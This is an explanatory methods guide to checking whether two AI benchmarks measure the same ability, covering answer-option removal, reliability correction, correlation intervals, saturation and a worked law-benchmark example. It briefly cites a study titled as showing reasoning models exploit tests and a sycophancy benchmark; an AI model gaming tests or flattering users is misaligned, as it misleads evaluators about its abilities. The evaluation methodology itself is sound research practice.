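Removing the answer options sometimes leaves the ranking unchanged. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, average accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 70% without the options, but the six chatbots kept the same ranking. Two unrelated rankings of six chatbots would have only a 1 in 720 chance of matching exactly, so this is good evidence that the two formats rank these chatbots alike.

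A drop in accuracy changes the ranking only if it is larger for some models than for others. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) gave five models the same questions with and without answer options. On a test of sycophancy, scores were 19.6 points lower on average without options. The drop was 2.9 points for GPT-5.2 and 32.9 for a Claude Opus model, so a 20-point lead for the Claude model with options would become a 10-point deficit without them. Some of this could come from the grader, since a language model judged the written answers. The samples were also small, with 10 to 70 answers for each model under each set of conditions.

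*ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven models on six medical cases, with and without answer options, keeping the patient, images and question the same. Of the 42 pass-or-fail results, 16 differed between the two formats. Ten went from fail to pass when the options were removed, and six went from pass to fail. But six of those ten came from a single case about the neck. Some results might also have changed if the models had answered the same version twice, so repeating each format would show how many changes to expect by chance.

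Converting a benchmark from multiple choice to free response can also change its mix of questions, because many multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) kept 7,130 of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions for this reason. Both formats should therefore use the same reduced set, because otherwise a change in model rankings could come from the missing questions.

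The opposite experiment keeps the options and removes the questions. When Chandak and colleagues trained a small model on only the options from a two-option version of TruthfulQA, it picked the right answer 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. If two multiple-choice benchmarks ranked models the same way even without their questions, clues in the options could explain why the rankings agree. However, models without this training may use these clues less, since the small model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro's options before training, compared with the 41% mentioned earlier.

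Researchers can also change the content of the questions while keeping the format. GSM-plus-mini contains altered versions of GSM8K's problems, and Wang and Heckel found that the two benchmarks ranked models similarly even before any extra preparation. This counts against the two drawing on different abilities, but the content changed little because both test grade-school mathematics. A stronger test would compare arithmetic and history questions with the same format, difficulty and scoring. If the two sets of questions produced rankings that differed more than rankings from repeated runs of the same test, format and scoring could no longer explain the difference.

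## How should one test whether two benchmarks measure the same thing?

No single method can show that two benchmarks measure the same thing, because each leaves at least one other explanation open. A good test combines several methods, starting with the easiest checks, since a failure there can make the harder ones unnecessary.

| Step | What it rules out | On a small budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the construct and a rival explanation | Theories invented to fit the results | Keep, since it costs nothing |
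| 2. Choose the models and remove near-copies | False precision, and patterns peculiar to one family | Keep |
| 3. Check for saturation and noise | Disagreement that comes from unreliable scores | Keep, using two halves of each benchmark |
| 4. Correlate the scores, with an interval | Agreement or disagreement by luck | Keep |
| 5. Remove general ability | Agreement because some models are better at nearly everything | Keep, using published scores |
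| 6. Change the format | Agreement that comes from a shared format or grader | Use about 100 questions |
| 7. Rate the content | Copied questions, and demands that only one benchmark makes | Read 50 questions from each |
| 8. Predict held-out scores | A relationship that holds only for the models used to find it | Skip, unless one benchmark is to replace the other |
| 9. Train or alter a model | Separate abilities that developers happen to improve together | Skip, but don't then claim a shared ability |

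A developer can compare a new benchmark with existing ones without running all the old ones, because Desai and colleagues have released their models' answers, which took about 1,050 GPU-hours to collect. The developer only has to run the new benchmark on some of the same models, with instructions and settings that match as closely as possible. On four benchmarks with short written answers, Desai and colleagues' rankings of three models had an average correlation of only 0.25 with HELM's, probably because HELM had shown the models example answers first.

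### State the claim and a rival

To be testable, a claim that two benchmarks measure the same thing must name the ability they measure. For example, two law benchmarks might both measure the ability to apply legal rules to a set of facts. Alternatively, both might measure careful reading of long passages. A third benchmark with long passages but no law can help distinguish these explanations. If the law benchmarks measure only careful reading, their scores should agree with scores on the third benchmark about as well as they agree with each other.

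The test is more demanding when the comparison benchmark closely resembles the one being tested. Comparing a law benchmark with a mathematics benchmark is an easy test because the two differ in almost everything. Comparing it with a medical exam that has the same multiple-choice format and equally long questions is a much harder test.

It also helps to write down beforehand which results would count as agreement, which as a difference, and which as inconclusive, because some correlations in a large table will fit almost any theory by chance.

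### Choose the models

The models should resemble the ones the conclusion is about, without a much wider range of ages and sizes.

One should also remove near-copies of the same model. Hardy and colleagues use the term "pseudo-replication" for counting them separately. Keeping one version of each base model is a good start.

It is also worth dropping any model that helped select the questions. Developers often keep questions that certain models get wrong, which lowers those models' scores. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of grammar and translation, filtered its questions this way with models from five companies. Meta's models scored 0.12 higher on questions chosen without a Meta model. The same comparison showed a gain of 0.07 for DeepSeek's and xAI's models and no clear effect for OpenAI's or Google's. If two benchmarks filtered their questions with the same model, models from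 its family could score unexpectedly low on both, and the benchmarks would agree more for a reason unrelated to what they measure.

### Check that the scores can separate the models

A benchmark can't rank models that all score about the same. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest level anyone can expect. If the top models are indistinguishable at a lower level, the benchmark has stagnated, and the scores of better models may spread out again. By the paper's index, 29 of 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation.

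The index starts from the gap between the best model and the fifth best, divided by the gap's standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √(s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m).

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores and m is the effective number of questions. The index is e^(−R²), so it is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise.

The standard formula would use the actual number of questions for m, but Akhtar and colleagues use its square root to stop very large benchmarks from dominating their results. Suppose a benchmark has 1,600 questions and the two scores are 91% and 88%. With m = 1,600, the gap is 2.8 standard errors, which is fairly clear evidence of a difference. With m = 40, the gap is only 0.4 standard errors and the index is 0.83, which counts as high saturation. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions instead, benchmarks kept nearly the same order (a correlation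 of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same category. The ordinary standard error is better for checking two particular benchmarks.

Desai and colleagues' check compares the best model with the median one, so it covers a different part of the ranking. A benchmark can separate strong models from average ones and still be useless for choosing among the top five.

Noise matters even when a benchmark isn't saturated. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time, from data noise, which arises because the benchmark contains one set of questions rather than another equally good set. Running a benchmark several times reveals only the prediction noise.

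For many benchmarks, Wang found that the standard error of the difference in accuracy between two similar models is about √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is their accuracy and N is the number of questions. With 500 questions and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so a gap of less than about 4 points could easily be due to chance.

Prediction noise was usually the larger of the two, so averaging several answers to each question can help a lot. On HumanEval's 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half must differ by 8 points for the difference to be significant when they give one answer per problem. With many answers per problem, a difference of 2 to 4 points is enough.

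Developers who train their own models have another measure that takes little compute. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) divides the gap between the best and worst models' scores by the variation in one model's scores over the last stretch of its training, both relative to the average score. Across benchmarks, this ratio correlated at 0.79 with how often a ranking of small models held for larger ones. The ratio can mislead when one model scores far below the others, because that model alone makes the gap large.

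### Put an interval around the correlation

The usual way to calculate an interval for a correlation r first converts it to

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n independent models. One adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, then converts both ends back to correlations.

Suppose two benchmarks share only five models and their scores correlate at 0.73, the typical correlation in Epoch AI's matrix. Fisher's z is then 0.93, with a standard error of 1/√2, or 0.71. The 95% interval for z runs from −0.46 to 2.31, which corresponds to correlations from −0.43 to 0.98. The result is therefore compatible with anything from moderate disagreement to almost perfect agreement.

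*One Capability or Many?* reports an average correlation of 0.79 from 96 model entries. If the entries were independent, the interval would run from 0.70 to 0.86. But many are related, and if they held only as much information as 30 independent models, the interval would run from 0.60 to 0.90. The formula is meant for Pearson correlations, and intervals for rank correlations should be slightly wider.

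Desai and colleagues handle relatedness by resampling whole families of models:

1. Draw families at random, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original sample.
2. Include every model from each family drawn.
3. Recalculate the correlation.
4. Repeat thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling model families covers uncertainty about the models but not about the questions. *RehearsalBench* (2026), a test of whether models can predict the effects of changes at a company, compares its ranking of 12 models with their ranking on real changes. The correlation is 0.92, but it falls to 0.73 without two changes at US banks. The published interval for the correlation treats the benchmark's own ranking as exact, so it leaves out the noise in the benchmark's scores. Resampling the questions along with the model families would include that noise.

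### Correct for unreliable scores

Noise also makes correlations too low on average, and adding models doesn't fix this. A benchmark's reliability, the share of the variance in its scores that isn't noise, is also the square of the correlation between the actual scores and the scores the benchmark would give without noise. If the noise in two benchmarks is unrelated, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂).

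If two benchmarks have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, measurement error multiplies their true correlation by the square root of the product of those reliabilities, about 0.85. A true correlation of 0.94 would then appear as about 0.80, so a moderate observed correlation doesn't prove that two benchmarks measure different things.

Dividing the observed correlation and both ends of its interval by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities corrects for measurement error. With these reliabilities, the interval from 0.70 to 0.86 becomes 0.83 to 1.01, so even with 96 independent models, one couldn't rule out that the two benchmarks measure the same thing. A corrected value slightly above 1 can happen by chance, but one far above 1 usually means the reliability estimates are too low.

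Splitting a benchmark into random halves and correlating models' scores on the two halves gives an estimate of its reliability. If the halves correlate at h, the whole benchmark's reliability is about 2h/(1 + h), which is higher than h because a longer test is less noisy. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, did this for five benchmarks on Hugging Face's leaderboard. The correlation between the halves' model rankings ranged from 0.943 (WinoGrande, a test of common sense) to 0.994 (HellaSwag), so even WinoGrande's reliability would be about 0.97.

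Those models ranged from almost random to very capable, and reliability falls when models' scores are closer together. By Wang's formula, a benchmark with 500 questions and scores near 70% has a reliability of about 0.98 if the scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, but only 0.77 if the standard deviation is 3 points. One should therefore calculate reliability from the same models as the correlation rather than copy it from another study.

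Reliability also depends on what counts as error. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) illustrates this with simulated ratings by language models. The ratings' consistency was 0.93 when only the run changed, but 0.74 when the wording of the instructions and the choice of rating model also counted as sources of error.

Benchmarks for AI agents have a similar problem, because each model works through a scaffold, software that gives it tools and carries out its actions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine such benchmarks had reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking combinations of model and scaffold, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models themselves. These figures are rough, since each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, but the lowest reliability would limit that benchmark's correlation with even a perfect measure of the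 same ability to about 0.39. Even with an unlimited number of tasks, its reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. Two agent benchmarks should therefore be compared using the same scaffolds, preferably several, because a single shared scaffold could also create agreement by favouring the same models on both.

When a language model grades the answers, high consistency between questions doesn't show that the grades are right. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a common consistency measure was 0.5223 for grades by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.5231 for grades with no errors. Checking a sample of the grades by hand is a better test.

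The scoring method can change the correlation between two benchmarks as much as noise can. Li and colleagues found that model rankings on MMLU's college and high-school chemistry questions had a correlation of 0.439 when scored by plain accuracy, but 0.904 when the scoring accounted for how hard each question is and how well it separates models. For noise alone to lower 0.90 to 0.44, both sets would need reliabilities of only about 0.49. The 0.439 therefore doesn't show that high-school and college chemistry need different abilities. But Li and colleagues report no unrelated pair for comparison, so their method might raise the correlation between any two tests.

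### Look for other explanations

After controlling for general ability, one should compare the partial correlation between the two benchmarks' scores with both zero and the value expected for two equally noisy versions of the same test. If the interval around the estimate contains both values, the result doesn't show whether the benchmarks measure the same thing.

To test whether question format affects the scores, one can give models the same questions from both benchmarks with and without answer options, then correlate the scores within and across formats. A hundred questions are enough only if the models' accuracies differ widely, since at 70% accuracy a gap of less than 9 points could be due to chance.

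One can compare the content of two benchmarks without special software by mixing 50 questions from each and asking someone who knows neither benchmark to sort them into two piles. If the sorting is no better than chance, the questions are probably similar in subject and style. If it is nearly perfect, the sorter's reasons provide a list of differences worth testing.

The predictive test should hold out the newest models. *One Capability or Many?* gives developers a rule based on its structural and predictive tests. Under this rule, a new benchmark that passes both tests adds a construct, one that passes only the predictive test shares some smaller pattern with the others, and one that passes neither just measures general progress again. The last conclusion is too strong, because a real construct can fail both tests when there are few models or the scores are noisy.

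If the scores still can't distinguish between the explanations, the next step is to experiment by training copies of an open model on each benchmark's task. This requires only one suitable model, whereas estimating a partial correlation precisely can require hundreds.

### An invented law benchmark

Suppose a developer tests 40 unrelated models on a new law benchmark, an older law benchmark and a mathematics benchmark. Each benchmark correlates at 0.90 with an index of general ability that includes none of the three.

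| Pair | Correlation | Partial correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New law and older law | 0.84 | 0.16 | −0.17 to 0.45 |
| New law and mathematics | 0.82 | 0.05 | −0.27 to 0.36 |

The new benchmark's correlation of 0.84 with the other law benchmark is weak evidence that it measures legal ability, because its correlation with mathematics is 0.82 and general ability alone would produce 0.81 in both cases. After controlling for general ability, the correlation between the two law benchmarks is slightly larger than the one with mathematics, but neither differs reliably from zero.

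A partial correlation of 0.16 would need about 155 independent models to be significant. If 0.16 were the true value, a study of that size would have only about a 50% chance of detecting it, and an 80% chance would require about 310 models. The developer would need about 680 independent models, possibly more than exist, to show that the link with law is stronger than the link with mathematics, assuming that the older law benchmark and the mathematics benchmark share nothing beyond general ability.

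The developer can learn more by measuring the noise. If both law benchmarks have a reliability of 0.90, two versions of the same test would have a partial correlation of 0.47. That is just above the interval's upper end, which is slight evidence that the benchmarks aren't equivalent. But if both reliabilities are 0.88, the correlation would be 0.37, well inside the interval. Because a difference of 0.02 in reliability changes the conclusion, the developer should split both benchmarks into halves many times, or collect more answers to each question, before looking for more models.

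If both law benchmarks are multiple choice and the mathematics benchmark isn't, the difference in format could easily explain a gap between 0.84 and 0.82. A multiple-choice medical exam would be a better comparison.

For now, the developer can report that the new benchmark ranks these 40 models much as the other two do, but not whether it measures anything specific to law. To test that, the developer could train one copy of an open model on the older law benchmark's practice questions and another copy on medical questions. If the law training raises the new benchmark's score clearly more than the medical training does, that would be some evidence that the new benchmark measures something specific to law.

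### What the results allow one to conclude

| Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| A high correlation and nothing else | The benchmarks rank these models alike. Whether they measure the same thing is undecided. |
| A partial correlation clearly above zero and above the rival's, in more than one format | They share something beyond general ability, probably the construct. |
| The same, and training on either task raises both scores more than unrelated training does | They draw on a shared ability, at least in the trained models. |
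| A partial correlation near zero, with a narrow interval and reliable scores | They agree mainly because of general ability. |
| An interval that includes both zero and the value for two versions of one test | Undecided |
| A low correlation between noisy or saturated benchmarks | Undecided |
| A low correlation even after correction, with a narrow interval and the same format and scoring | They measure at least partly different things in these models. |
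| Agreement that disappears when the format changes | The format produced much of the agreement. |
| A strongly negative correlation | They are related, possibly through one tendency that helps on one benchmark and hurts on the other. |
| Accurate predictions for models left out of the analysis | One can stand in for the other for similar models. Whether they measure the same thing is undecided. |

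Most mistakes leave signs that are easy to check for:

| Mistake | How it shows itself |
|---|---|
| Counting related models as independent | The interval becomes much wider when one resamples whole families. |
| Mixing models of very different ages or sizes | The correlation drops sharply among similar models. |
| Relying on a saturated benchmark | The top models change places when one repeats the test. |
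| Mistaking noise for a difference | Two halves of one benchmark agree hardly better than the two benchmarks do. |
| Underestimating reliability | The corrected correlation is far above 1. |
| Including the two benchmarks in the general index | Partial correlations are negative for most pairs, even closely related ones. |
| Testing no rival | Almost any other benchmark would have passed too. |
| Choosing the theory after seeing the correlations | The result disappears in a new set of models. |
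| Treating "not significant" as "no relationship" | The interval includes values large enough to matter. |
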